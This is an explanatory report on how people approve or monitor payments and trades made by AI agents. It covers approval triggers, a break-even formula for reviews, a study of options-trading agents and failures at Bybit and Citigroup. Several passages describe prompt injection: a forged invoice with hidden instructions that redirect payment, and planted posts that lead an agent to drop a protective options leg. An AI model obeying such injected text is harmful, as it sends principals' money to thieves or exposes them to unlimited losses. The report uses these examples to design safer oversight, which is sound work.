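# Human approval of transactions by AI agents, and how it fails when errors are fast or correlated

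## How AI agents pay and trade, and where a person can step in

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions for a person or firm, called the principal. Some agents can now spend money. A company's agent may pay supplier invoices, a shopper's agent may check out with a stored card, and a trading agent may buy and sell from a crypto wallet. Agents can make mistakes and outsiders can trick them, so the usual safeguard is to require a person to approve certain payments before they go out, or to have a person watch the agent and stop it if needed.

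Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) recommend human approval or intervention for high-risk and high-value transactions in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). But they caution that a reviewer may not be enough when failures happen within a very short time or in clusters. Citing the Bank of England, they also warn that the delay from approval could increase liquidity risk, the risk of lacking cash when a payment falls due. Agents still make few payments, so most of the evidence on both concerns comes from older automation in banking and trading.

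### One supplier payment from start to finish

Suppose a furniture maker in Ohio lets an agent pay its suppliers. The finance manager first writes a mandate, a recorded authority given in advance. It allows the agent to pay invoices from suppliers on an approved list, out of one account, up to $20,000 per payment. Writing the mandate is the first point where a person can intervene, and the only one that covers all later payments at once, so carelessness here, such as an extra zero in the limit or a supplier list that nobody has pruned for years, affects everything the agent does afterwards.

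A timber merchant then emails an invoice for $1,850. The agent extracts the amount, the due date and the bank account number, looks for a matching purchase order and drafts a payment instruction. Ordinary rule-following software compares the draft with the mandate. The firm has also set an approval threshold, which holds any payment over $5,000 or to a new payee in a queue until an employee approves or rejects it. Other payments go straight to the bank. The $20,000 cap is a hard limit, which the software enforces whether or not anyone is at work.

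The bank runs its own checks, such as fraud scoring and sanctions screening, and then passes the payment on for settlement. An employee watching outgoing payments can still cancel this one until the bank executes it. The employee has all night to do so if the payment is dated for tomorrow, but only seconds if it is instant. Once the payment has settled, the merchant has the money, and an employee who finds a mistake at the end of the month can only try to get it back.

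Trades pass through more stages. An order becomes a trade, then a cleared obligation, then a settlement, and finally a record (Gong 2026, *Agent-to-Agent Finance*). A person can withdraw an order while it waits in the market, but once it meets a matching order, the principal owes the money or the shares, even if settlement comes a day later.

### Three layers and the point of no return

Davidovic and Tourpe divide the process into three layers. In the first, intent and orchestration, the agent turns a goal into a structured instruction. These agents run on large language models, which draw their output from probability distributions, so the same request can produce different instructions. The second layer, control and authorization, checks each instruction against fixed rules, including the mandate, spending limits and sanctions lists, and then approves it, rejects it or returns it to the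 agent for revision. The third layer, settlement, executes approved instructions without altering or reinterpreting them. The separation is meant to keep the agent's variable output away from settlement, which is irreversible. Davidovic and Tourpe present this as a design principle and do not claim that all existing systems follow it.

The furniture maker's mandate and its approval queue both belong to the second layer. Fixed rules alone would not be enough, because a payment can be permissible and still be wrong. If the agent misplaces the decimal point and reads $1,850 as $18,500, the payment would still settle under those rules, because the supplier is on the list and the sum is under $20,000. Only the approval threshold sends the payment to someone who can check it against the invoice.

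Approval also fills a legal gap. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that most payment regimes expect each payment order to trace back to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognized agent. A mandate authorizes a class of payments but doesn't identify any particular one. When an employee approves the timber invoice, the firm has an instruction for that specific payment.

Finality is the point after which the payment system can no longer reverse a payment. Until then, correcting a mistake only means cancelling an instruction, which costs almost nothing. Afterwards, the principal has to recover the money from a recipient who may refuse, be insolvent or have disappeared. That is why the last check before settlement matters most, and why Davidovic and Tourpe see a strong case for controls that can interrupt an agent before then.

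Credit cards protect the payer from a mistaken payment better than other means of payment do. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide to the American rules by the law firm Goodwin, a card payment counts as authorized if whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This arguably covers an agent that overstepped its instructions. But the cardholder can still dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The card issuer must credit the account after a reasonable investigation, and in practice the merchant bears the loss.

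Instant payments and blockchain transfers mostly offer no such way to reverse a payment. After an instant payment, the payer's bank can request a return, but the payee may decline. On a public blockchain there may be no bank to ask, and the sender depends on whoever controls the receiving wallet. A blockchain transfer that nobody can technically undo may still lack legal finality, which according to Davidovic and Tourpe depends on explicit legal recognition. The recipient is then exposed to a later reversal, for instance in an insolvency. The sender may be able to sue, but still can't simply cancel the transfer.

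American law gives little protection for ordinary bank transfers either. Goodwin says that under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a transfer is presumed to be authorized once the consumer has given an agent the credentials, even if the agent does something the consumer never intended. Businesses fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If the bank and its customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the payment order generally binds the customer, even if the customer didn't authorize it. So if $18,500 does go out to the timber merchant, the furniture maker would have to rely on the merchant's honesty or a claim against the agent's provider, and could expect little from the bank.

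### Approval, monitoring and audit

Human oversight of an agent takes three forms. With approval, often called human in the loop, the agent waits for a person to agree before it executes a transaction. With monitoring, often called human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can stop it. With an audit, a person examines the records after the payments are done.

Approval delays every payment in the queue, including the correct ones, but it also holds wrong payments until someone has looked at them. Monitoring doesn't delay correct payments, but someone has to notice a wrong one before it becomes final. With instant payments, a person will rarely catch the first wrong payment in time but may stop later ones. An audit comes too late to prevent the payments it examines, but it can show which mandate to tighten and provide evidence for disputes. Goodwin expects the outcome of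 a dispute over whether an agent exceeded its authority to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post by Munday on the Bank of England's staff blog, summarizes four steps by which the card network Visa expects agents to take on more. Agents first recommend products, then make payments that the user verifies. In the third step they pay under preset rules, for example renewing a service when usage reaches some level, and eventually they run whole chains of payments together with other agents. From the third step on, the user no longer approves each payment. Oversight then depends on the mandate, monitoring and audit, plus approval of any payments that cross a set threshold.

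### Mistakes and manipulation

An action is erroneous when the agent gets something wrong without anyone trying to make it do so. Examples include the misread invoice and a hallucination, which is a plausible but false statement that a model generates, such as an account number that appears in no document. Munday warns that agents may also retry transactions in unexpected ways, which could mean paying the same bill twice. An action is also erroneous if the agent goes beyond its instructions unprompted, even if it read every document correctly.

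Malicious actions are caused by outsiders. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the agent will read and the model will treat as an instruction. A forged invoice from the timber merchant might contain an instruction to use new bank details, hidden from human readers. The purchase order exists and the amount is right, but the money goes to a thief. Hunton (2026), another law firm, lists other frauds that worry banks, including bots that pose as legitimate agents, the theft of login details from an agent's provider, and fraud rings that use agents to multiply purchases and refunds.

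Unlike a mistake, an attacker can adapt to a reviewer's checks. For example, one who learns that payments above $5,000 wait for approval will ask for $4,900. Afterwards, an attack and a mistake can be hard to tell apart. Davidovic and Tourpe note that it is hard under existing legal rules to separate unauthorized use from the user's own negligence when an agent hallucinates and misdirects funds.

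### Agents in use in late 2026

Card networks have gone furthest in opening their systems to agents. Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay and Agent Suite use registration, cryptographic signatures and network tokens (stand-ins for the card number) to tell legitimate agents from malicious bots. According to Goodwin, Visa also requires companies that offer agent payments to authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep a record of each transaction.

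AI agents can enter trading most easily through crypto-assets. Gong explains that conventional finance requires an agent to go through account opening, identity and money-laundering checks, and a decision about who is liable, whereas a blockchain already lets a software-controlled wallet deal with financial protocols directly. The broker Charles Schwab is developing connections that would let a client's agent read information but not move money.

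In October 2026, however, US banks blocked outside AI agents from customer accounts. Many of these agents had logged in with the customer's own username and password. The details come from Hunton, IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* and PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

| Institution | Measure on outside agents | What remains possible | Source |
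| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan Chase | No action inside customer accounts | Reading data through open banking providers | Hunton |
| Citigroup | No login and no transactions on its digital platforms | Limited read-only access through certain providers | Hunton |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorized agents | Controlled read-only connections, in development | Hunton |
| Bank of America | Restricts access to deposits; wants a human to authorize money leaving an account | Reading balances through authorized connectors | IBTimes UK, PYMNTS |
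| Wells Fargo | No outright block; new terms from 24 November | Use at the customer's own risk | Hunton |

Hunton thinks the immediate trigger was the launch of Muse, a personal assistant from Meta. An agent that logs in with the customer's password has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail, and Hunton considers it indistinguishable from the customer. That may be too strong, because Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* cites a banking source who told Reuters that banks typically spot and block such transactions.

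So far these are precautions. The October reports confirmed no customer losses, Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents without having seen a rogue one on its systems, and Schwab's chief executive said agents try to move client money 10 to 20 times a week. Banks also have a commercial motive. Agents that move idle balances from checking accounts paying about 0.1 percent into something paying 3.3 percent or more would cost them cheap deposits, by one estimate $47 billion a year.

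Changes to customer terms may matter as much as the blocks. According to Wells Fargo's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), requests that arrive through an outside AI tool may count as the customer's own. *Bankerna*, from the Swedish business site Realtid, adds that customers must withdraw an agent's authority themselves, keep proof that they did, and remain responsible for the agent until the bank has been notified. JPMorgan's updated agreement, effective 1 January 2027, also treats the agent's instructions as the customer's. Citi, PNC and Citizens followed in November, and TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that the customer is responsible even if someone hacks the agent.

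Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out that such terms do not automatically override federal consumer protection. But on Goodwin's reading of Regulation E, customers who have handed over their password have little protection. Wells Fargo also disclaims any duty to monitor what agents do, so its customers cannot count on the bank to review an agent's payments. They have to arrange any human approval themselves or through the agent's provider.

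## Which transactions should need a person's approval

Anyone who wants a person to approve an agent's payments has to decide which ones should wait. If every payment waits, the agent saves little work, and the reviewer has to find a few wrong payments among hundreds of correct ones. If hardly any wait, most mistakes go through. The furniture maker chose two conditions, an amount over $5,000 and a payee the firm has never paid before. Firms can use several other conditions, or triggers, and can work out roughly how high to set the amount limit from a few estimates.

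### What can trigger a review

An amount trigger holds any payment above a set sum for a person's approval. Employees understand it at once, software can apply it without judgement, and it directs the reviewer to the payments where a single mistake costs most. But it checks each payment separately. Under a $1,000 threshold, an agent can make 100 payments of $900 and move $90,000 without anyone reviewing any of them. An agent that misses the bank's confirmation and keeps retrying the same $900 invoice would do the same, with no attacker involved.

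A cumulative trigger closes this gap by adding payments up. Suppose the firm also holds any payment that would bring the agent's total over the past 24 hours above $5,000. The first five payments of $900 go out, $4,500 in all, and the sixth is held. The reviewer should see all six, since the sixth looks as ordinary as the others. If the total restarts at midnight, the agent can spend $4,500 shortly before and another $4,500 shortly after, so a rolling 24 hours is safer than a calendar day. If ten agents each have their own total, together they can spend ten times as much before any payment is held for review.

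European rules on electronic payments combine a limit on each payment with a limit on the running total. Payment providers normally have to apply strong customer authentication, meaning that payers prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a registered phone. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, a provider may skip this for a remote payment of up to €30 if the payer's earlier remote payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Someone with stolen card details therefore can't keep making €29 payments indefinitely. The same two limits would work for approval, although authentication only establishes who is paying, not whether the payment is correct. The figures date from 2018 and may change, since the EU has been revising the underlying law since 2023.

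A frequency trigger counts payments and ignores their size. If an agent got stuck in a loop and bought the same $2 data file every five seconds, it would take about three and a half hours to spend $5,000. A limit of 20 payments an hour would stop it in less than two minutes, after it had spent $40. But legitimate payments also come in bursts, for instance on payday or at the end of the month, so the limit has to allow for the firm's usual payment pattern.

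A new-payee trigger holds the firm's first payment to any account. It catches ordinary-sized payments to the wrong account, which a limit on amounts would miss. The software has to compare account numbers as well as names, or the forged timber invoice with new bank details would pass as a payment to an old supplier. The trigger does not catch a wrong amount sent to the right supplier, and it would hold nearly every payment at a firm that rarely buys from the same seller twice.

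A firm can require approval based on how hard a payment is to reverse, which depends on the payment method. It might let its agent spend up to $2,000 by card without review, because a cardholder can dispute the charge, but require approval for any instant payment or blockchain transfer above $200, because those are harder to reverse.

A risk score is one number calculated from several signals, such as the amount, the age of the payee's bank details, the time of day and how far the payment departs from earlier ones. Software holds payments that score above a cut-off. This method can catch a payment whose signals each look normal but are unusual in combination. However, the reviewer may not be able to tell why the software held a payment, and a cut-off of 60 points is harder for a manager to judge than one of $5,000.

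### The amount at which a review pays for itself

A review is worthwhile if it saves more money than it costs. Let x be the amount of a payment, p the probability that it is wrong, and r the share the firm recovers if a wrong payment goes out. Without a review, the expected loss is x·p·(1 − r). Reviewers catch only a share d of wrong payments, so a review saves x·p·(1 − r)·d on average.

The reviewer's time costs a fixed sum c, whatever the amount. The payment also waits for T hours, and each hour costs a share h of the amount, for example through late fees, a lost discount or a price that moves in the meantime. The delay thus costs x·h·T. A review pays when

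x·p·(1 − r)·d > c + x·h·T

Collecting the terms that contain x on one side and dividing gives the break-even amount, x*:

x* = c / (p·(1 − r)·d − h·T)

Suppose a review takes about five minutes (T = 0.08 hours) of an employee who costs $60 an hour, so each review costs about $5 (c = $5). One payment in 500 is wrong (p = 0.2%), the firm recovers a fifth of the money it sends by mistake (r = 20%), and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors (d = 60%). An hour's delay costs 0.01 percent of the amount, or $1 on a payment of $10,000. The review saves an average of 0.096 percent of the amount, while the five-minute delay costs 0.0008 percent. Dividing $5 by the difference gives a threshold of about $5,250.

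These figures are made up, but they describe a plausible normal day, and they suggest that the furniture maker's $5,000 threshold is about right. Reviewing a $20,000 payment would save $19.20 on average and cost $5.16. Reviewing a $900 payment would save 86 cents and cost $5.01, so the 100 payments of $900 are not worth reviewing one by one. A cumulative trigger still makes economic sense if an employee can look over the whole run in a few minutes, because that review covers $90,000 and saves far more than it costs.

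The threshold depends heavily on the estimates. Each row below changes one input from the example and keeps the others the same.

| Change from the example | Break-even amount |
| --- | --- |
| No change | $5,250 |
| One payment in 50 is wrong (p = 2%) | $520 |
| One payment in 5,000 is wrong (p = 0.02%) | $56,800 |
| The firm recovers nothing (r = 0) | $4,200 |
| The firm recovers 90 percent (r = 90%) | $44,600 |
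| Reviewers catch one error in ten (d = 10%) | $32,900 |
| A review costs $20 (c = $20) | $21,000 |

A single threshold for all payments is therefore hard to justify. If payments to new payees go wrong ten times as often as others, the firm should start reviewing them at about a tenth of the threshold for other payments. The method of payment matters most when it makes mistakes largely recoverable. Reducing the recoverable share from a fifth to zero lowers the threshold by only about $1,000, but increasing that share to 90 percent raises the threshold more than eightfold.

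The formula gives a threshold only if the review saves more per dollar than the delay costs. Otherwise no payment is large enough to justify a review, which can happen when a long queue delays payments for hours.

Firms can calculate c and T from payroll and the time stamps in the approval queue, and estimate r from past attempts to recover money. The cost of delay is harder to estimate because it rarely rises steadily with time. Most payments can wait an afternoon at no cost, but a few will miss a deadline and incur a penalty.

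Firms rarely know p and d. A wrong payment that a reviewer approves may never be discovered, so recorded errors understate both the number of mistakes and the share that reviewers miss. But the formula needs only the product of p and d, which is the share of reviewed payments that reviewers rightly stop. A firm can count these without knowing how many wrong payments reviewers approved. A reliable estimate takes many reviews, though. In the example, reviewers would stop 1.2 payments in every 1,000, so a sample of 1,000 has a 30 percent chance of containing none. The count also covers only payments that the firm already reviews. To learn about smaller ones, it would have to send some of them to reviewers at random. This would also stop attackers from counting on avoiding review by asking for slightly less than the threshold.

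Even a good estimate of an agent's error rate may be wrong within months. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warns that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

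The formula also relies on two assumptions that can fail. The first is that only average costs matter, but a firm that couldn't survive losing $20,000 has reason to review payments of that size even if the average saving is too small to justify the review. The second is that a wrong payment costs at most its own amount, which is true of an invoice but not of every trade.

### Scoring each action

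Setting different thresholds for new payees and for irreversible payments is a crude way to estimate risk. A finer method is to score each action before the agent takes it. In *AURA*, Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025) described such a method for AI agents in general and released it as open-source software.

AURA, short for Agent Autonomy Risk Assessment, works in steps. The software can split an agent's work into single actions. For each action, a language model identifies the context, for example whether a website is trustworthy and whether the user has proved their identity. It then proposes the dimensions along which the action might do harm, such as privacy, consent or reversibility, and gives the action a score between 0 and 1 on each. People can correct the dimensions and the scores. Finally the software takes a weighted average and multiplies it by 100. In the simplest case, with a single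 context, this is

γ = 100 × Σ(u·s) / Σu

where s is the score on a dimension and u the weight of that dimension. Satta Chiris and Mishra offer sample cut-offs. The software approves an action automatically if γ is below 30, applies safeguards such as a confirmation prompt between 30 and 60, and sends the action to a person from 60 upwards. It can also call in a person when its own assessment is uncertain, for instance because the scores conflict or it has no record of similar actions.

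Averaging can hide a serious risk, though. Suppose the model scores an agent's irreversible transfer at 0.9 for reversibility, 0.1 for privacy and 0.2 for fairness. With equal weights, γ is 40, and the transfer does not go to a person on that score alone. Including more dimensions makes the problem worse. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest one possible weighting that gives half the weight to universal dimensions and only a tenth to risks specific to the action. They partly address the problem by also measuring how unevenly the risk falls across dimensions, and they recommend a targeted review when one or two high scores stand out from a low average. A firm can also add fixed rules that usually override other safeguards. For payments, a sensible rule would be to always send large irreversible transfers to a person.

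AURA also stores earlier decisions. When the same action comes up again, it reuses the old score, and if a user consistently approves a kind of low-risk action, the agent can later go ahead without asking. This reduces the number of reviews, but a record of approvals is good evidence of safety only if the user was really checking.

Satta Chiris and Mishra did not report a test of whether the scores are right. They illustrate the method with one case, an agent that fills in sign-up forms on websites. Its action scored 58, just below the escalation threshold of 60, so the agent paused to confirm which email address to use and to verify the user. They say the method's benefits include fewer unintended registrations, but they give no measurements. We therefore don't know how many harmful actions would score below 60, or how many harmless ones would be sent to a reviewer. They also concede, after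 reviewing earlier research, that language models alone cannot evaluate risk reliably in most contexts.

A firm couldn't put γ into the break-even formula either, because a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60 percent of such actions go wrong. The firm would first have to measure how often actions with a given score are mistakes, which again requires many checked cases.

### Options trading, where approval is rare

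Many trading agents already available to the public have no firm approval step. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 26 systems in which a language model trades options or advises on options trades. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell shares, usually 100, at a fixed price (the strike) until a certain date. The seller receives a payment (the premium) and takes on the matching obligation.

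Wang and Saxena searched the code-sharing site GitHub, brokers' documentation and the research literature. They included all eight broker interfaces they found that give agents access to customer accounts, two academic systems, and the seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars, a rough sign of popularity. They added nine less popular projects to cover a wider range of designs.

Wang and Saxena then scored each system on 18 safeguards. Seven concern robustness, which is whether the system stops harmful orders when the market moves or the model makes a mistake, and eleven concern security against an attacker. A safeguard got full marks only if code, configuration or the broker's policy enforces it outside the language model. It got partial marks if it is optional, if the agent can switch it off, or if it depends on the model following an instruction. Such instructions offer little protection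 against manipulation because an attacker can write into the same text that contains them. Separately, they recorded how much each system can do without a person and how much money its orders could lose.

| What the system requires | Number of systems |
| --- | --- |
| No approval; the agent places orders by itself | 10 |
| A check that the agent can pass by itself, that is off by default, or that a setting removes | 7 |
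| A person's approval of every order in every configuration | 3 |
| The model can only reject orders | 2 |
| The system only gives advice | 4 |

Of the 26 systems, 17 can execute orders with no mandatory human step. Some of these have an approval step that the agent can complete itself or the user can turn off. The broker tastytrade requires a trial run before each order, which produces a token that must be submitted within 60 seconds, but the same agent can request and submit the token. Robinhood skips its approval step if the customer asks. The open-source program schwab-mcp drops human approval when the user starts it with a certain option.

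The share of 17 in 26 doesn't describe the market as a whole, because Wang and Saxena picked nine of the projects for their variety. Without those nine, the share is 13 of 17. The scores describe what developers and brokers document, which may differ from how a running system behaves. One person scored part of the sample, and language models helped with the rest. Wang and Saxena don't report checking how closely independent scorers would agree.

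All three systems that always require approval can still place an order with unlimited potential loss, because options traders limit the risk of selling one option by buying another. Suppose a trader sells a put option with a strike of $100, which obliges the trader to buy 100 shares at that price if the buyer demands it. The trader also buys a put with a strike of $95 as protection and keeps a net premium of $1 per share, or $100 in total. If the stock collapses, the trader buys at $100, sells at $95, and loses at most $400 after the premium. Without the protective put, a fall to zero would cost $9,900. The loss on an unprotected sale of a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy shares, has no upper limit because a share price can rise indefinitely.

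An attacker can get an agent to drop the protective put without telling it anything false. A news item or forum post might describe the put as a drag on returns, which it is in most months. The agent still proposes the trade it intended, on the same stock and in the same direction, and the customer must decide whether to approve a routine-looking order that brings in a premium. Wang and Saxena conclude that approval limits how often an agent acts but not how much one order can lose, because the agent may propose anything that the customer's account permits.

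This is an argument about the design, which Wang and Saxena did not test on customers. An experienced options trader might well notice a missing leg (one part of such a position), but many customers would not, and even an expert can't see the text that led the agent to propose the order. Some of the numbers that agents cite, such as a stock's implied volatility, also can't be checked on a price chart. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent.

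For approval to work here, the threshold has to apply to the most an order could lose, not its premium. A $5,250 threshold on the premium would let both versions of the put trade through, while the same threshold on the maximum loss would hold the unprotected version, which could lose $9,900, and pass the protected one, which could lose $400. Brokers can calculate the maximum loss exactly from the legs of an order, but only 4 of the 22 systems that can place orders compute it and enforce a limit on it beforehand. Wang and Saxena recommend that the broker show the customer this figure and ask for confirmation through a channel the agent does not control. The confirmation should apply only to that exact order, so that the agent cannot change the order afterwards.

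They also propose that brokers give agents a separate, narrower trading permission before the agents place any orders. American brokers already have to approve each customer for particular kinds of options trading, based on the customer's experience and finances. An agent normally inherits that permission, although the customer's experience is not evidence about the software. Under a narrower permission, the agent could not place unprotected orders, so a person would not have to catch each one.

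### What regulators and the industry want

Official guidance mostly asks firms to decide for themselves when an agent needs approval. The FSB has gone into the most detail. Its June 2026 draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) suggested human approval or dual authorization, in which two people have to agree, for agents' transactions above a certain value, but didn't specify an amount. It also suggested approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the scope that people originally gave the agent. A stricter option was to keep agents away from payment systems, so that a person has to make each payment.

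The FSB thought that having a person approve every decision might suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. In other cases, a person might step in only when the AI system has low confidence in its output. The FSB also recommended that firms define when an agent should move from one form of oversight to another, for instance because its performance has worsened. An agent might start out needing approval for every payment, then need it only for larger payments if it performs well, and need it for every payment again after a run of mistakes.

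The FSB's draft also advised firms to look into cases where people always approve what an agent recommends, and to reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions. A firm that ignores this advice may set its threshold assuming that d in the formula is 60 percent when it is actually close to zero.

The FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, strengthened its recommendations on agents. It asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and called more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB expects each firm to define the specific conditions based on the risks of the application. Letting firms set their own conditions fits the calculation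 above, in which the right threshold varies more than a hundredfold with the chance of error and the share of money a firm can recover.

The FSB also dropped the draft's recommendation to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". CNA reports that the final guidance instead tells firms that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Many firms already have signing limits for staff and could be tempted to give an agent a junior clerk's limit, but an agent also needs limits on the total and frequency of its payments, which nobody thought necessary for the clerk. A clerk with a $5,000 limit might make 30 payments a day and would probably question the tenth identical invoice, whereas an agent could make 30 payments in a minute without questioning any of them.

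None of this binds firms. The FSB described its draft as a menu of practices and expressly not as an international standard. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is also voluntary and covers agents in all industries. In it, the Authority asks organizations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions. A firm that followed the framework would review even a small blockchain transfer, because it is irreversible, while a firm that used a threshold based on value alone would not.

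The British authorities have been more concerned with speed. The Bank of England doubts that a person can approve every action an agent takes. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, published its expectations for AI agents in November 2026. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond providing information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Before anyone approves individual payments, firms have to work out which of these activities need the FCA's authorization.

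The FSB's June draft warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" and that staff might not notice an agent going astray or be able to intervene quickly, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. That is a reason to hold risky payments until a person approves them. But the faster agents work, the fewer of their actions people can review. JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has spoken of plans for agents that run alone for hours, though he considers the longer-running ones not yet ready for corporate use, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. An agent could hardly run alone for hours if it had to stop for approval at every step.

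Banks broadly support matching oversight to risk. JPMorganChase told the FSB that it strongly agreed with practices proportionate to an AI system's use and impact. In its comment, the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, objected to the assumption that oversight must always end with a human. It argued that other AI systems could check agents well enough in lower-risk uses, and perhaps more consistently than people. It thought AI might eventually prove better at oversight jobs in which meaningful events are infrequent.

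Approving payments is such a job. At an error rate of one in 500, a reviewer who handles 60 payments a day would see a wrong one about every eight working days. Software would plausibly check more consistently, and an AI check that costs a few cents would also make it worth checking payments far below $5,250. But a checker that runs on the same model as the agent may misread an invoice in the same way. The FSB's draft accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring, while the firm and its staff remain accountable for the result.

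## What a person checking a transaction can and cannot catch

The value of approval depends on what a reviewer notices in a payment request. The furniture maker's $5,000 threshold makes sense if reviewers catch 60 percent of wrong payments. If they catch only 10 percent, the payment size at which review breaks even, counting the cost of delay, rises from about $5,250 to $32,900. The agent may pay no more than $20,000 at once, so reviewing any single payment would, on average, cost more than it saves.

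The argument for approval has four premises:

1. The reviewer sees the transaction that will really take place.
2. The reviewer knows what the principal intended.
3. The reviewer has the time and attention to compare the two.
4. The reviewer is willing to refuse if they differ.

The reviewer stops a wrong payment if all four premises hold, but the payment goes out if any one fails. If each premise holds for 88 percent of wrong payments and the failures are unrelated, all four hold for 0.88⁴, or 60 percent, of them. If each held for 95 percent, the reviewer would stop 81 percent. An attacker needs to defeat only one premise and will pick the weakest.

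Three well-documented failures, one at a crypto exchange and two at Citigroup companies, show how the first three premises can be false. None of the failures involved an AI agent.

### Seeing the true transaction: Bybit, 2025

On or about 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in crypto-assets from the Bybit exchange. The FBI (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The money was in a cold wallet, kept offline for safety, and authorized employees had to sign each transfer out of it.

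According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, Bybit employees went to approve a routine transfer, and the screen showed what appeared to be a legitimate transaction with the right destination. They signed, but the attackers had tampered with the wallet software, which came from an outside supplier, so the transaction they approved was not the one they saw. Bybit says the attackers got in with the stolen credentials of one of the supplier's developers, and that two forensic firms found no sign of a break-in to Bybit's own systems.

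The signers knew what they wanted to do, nothing suggests they were in a hurry, and they had no reason to refuse a transfer that looked right. More signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same display. Bybit also could not simply reverse the transfer. The FBI reported that the thieves were quickly converting the assets and had spread them over thousands of blockchain addresses.

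An AI agent's approval screen can mislead even when there is no attacker. Suppose the furniture maker's agent misreads the timber merchant's $1,850 invoice as $18,500, then writes the summary the employee sees: "Timber merchant, $18,500, matches invoice." The summary gives the correct amount to be paid, but "matches invoice" is false because it rests on the same misreading. An employee who reads only the summary is relying on the agent's own account to check its work. The screen has to show the invoice next to the instruction the bank will receive. Wang and Saxena's advice to confirm options orders through a channel outside the agent's control addresses the same weakness.

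### Knowing what was intended: Citibank and Revlon, 2020

Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send them about $7.8 million in interest but sent almost $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the loan in full.

Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the case in New York, explained in his 2021 judgment how this happened. For technical reasons, the staff had to enter the transaction in the bank's loan software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then direct the principal to an internal account so that it would not leave the bank. That required entries in three fields, but the staff thought one was enough.

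Citibank required three people to handle such payments. A contractor entered the transaction, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. All three believed that the single entry would keep the principal inside the bank, so the screen looked correct to each of them. The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't state the amount. Because the interest was supposed to leave, the warning seemed consistent with the plan. The staff discovered the error the next day.

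All three reviewers knew the purpose of the payment, but they were wrong about which instruction would achieve it. A reviewer can't recognize an incorrect instruction without knowing what a correct one looks like.

The case also shows why a second or third approver may add little. If three reviewers each miss 40 percent of errors for unrelated reasons, all three miss only 6.4 percent of errors (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if a shared misunderstanding makes all three miss the same 20 percent of errors, and each independently misses a quarter of the rest, then each reviewer still misses 40 percent, but all three miss about 21 percent. Adding more reviewers with the same misunderstanding cannot reduce this below 20 percent. A firm gains more from adding one reviewer with different training or information.

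Getting the money back took more than two years. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they were entitled to it. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), overturned his judgment that September. In December Citibank settled with all ten lenders in the dispute, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

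People who review an agent's payments may know even less about what was intended than Citibank's staff did. An agent may read forty emails between the workshop and its suppliers, then ask an employee in accounts to approve a payment that reflects a discount, a partial delivery and a changed order. The employee can check that the numbers add up but not whether the timber arrived, which only the workshop foreman knows.

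### Time and attention: Citigroup, 2022

Another Citigroup company, Citigroup Global Markets in London, made an even larger mistake on the morning of 2 May 2022. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct it almost minute by minute. The Prudential Regulation Authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

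A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of another trade. The order system let traders enter either a sum of money or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader then had several chances to notice.

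| What the system displayed | What the trader could learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| The value field that the trader checked | Minus 58 million, because a price feed was down and the system used a price of −1 |
| Other fields on the same screen | The correct total, which the trader did not check |
| A pop-up with 711 warnings | That many orders were far too large, though only 18 lines were visible without scrolling |
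| A final confirmation box | The value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion |

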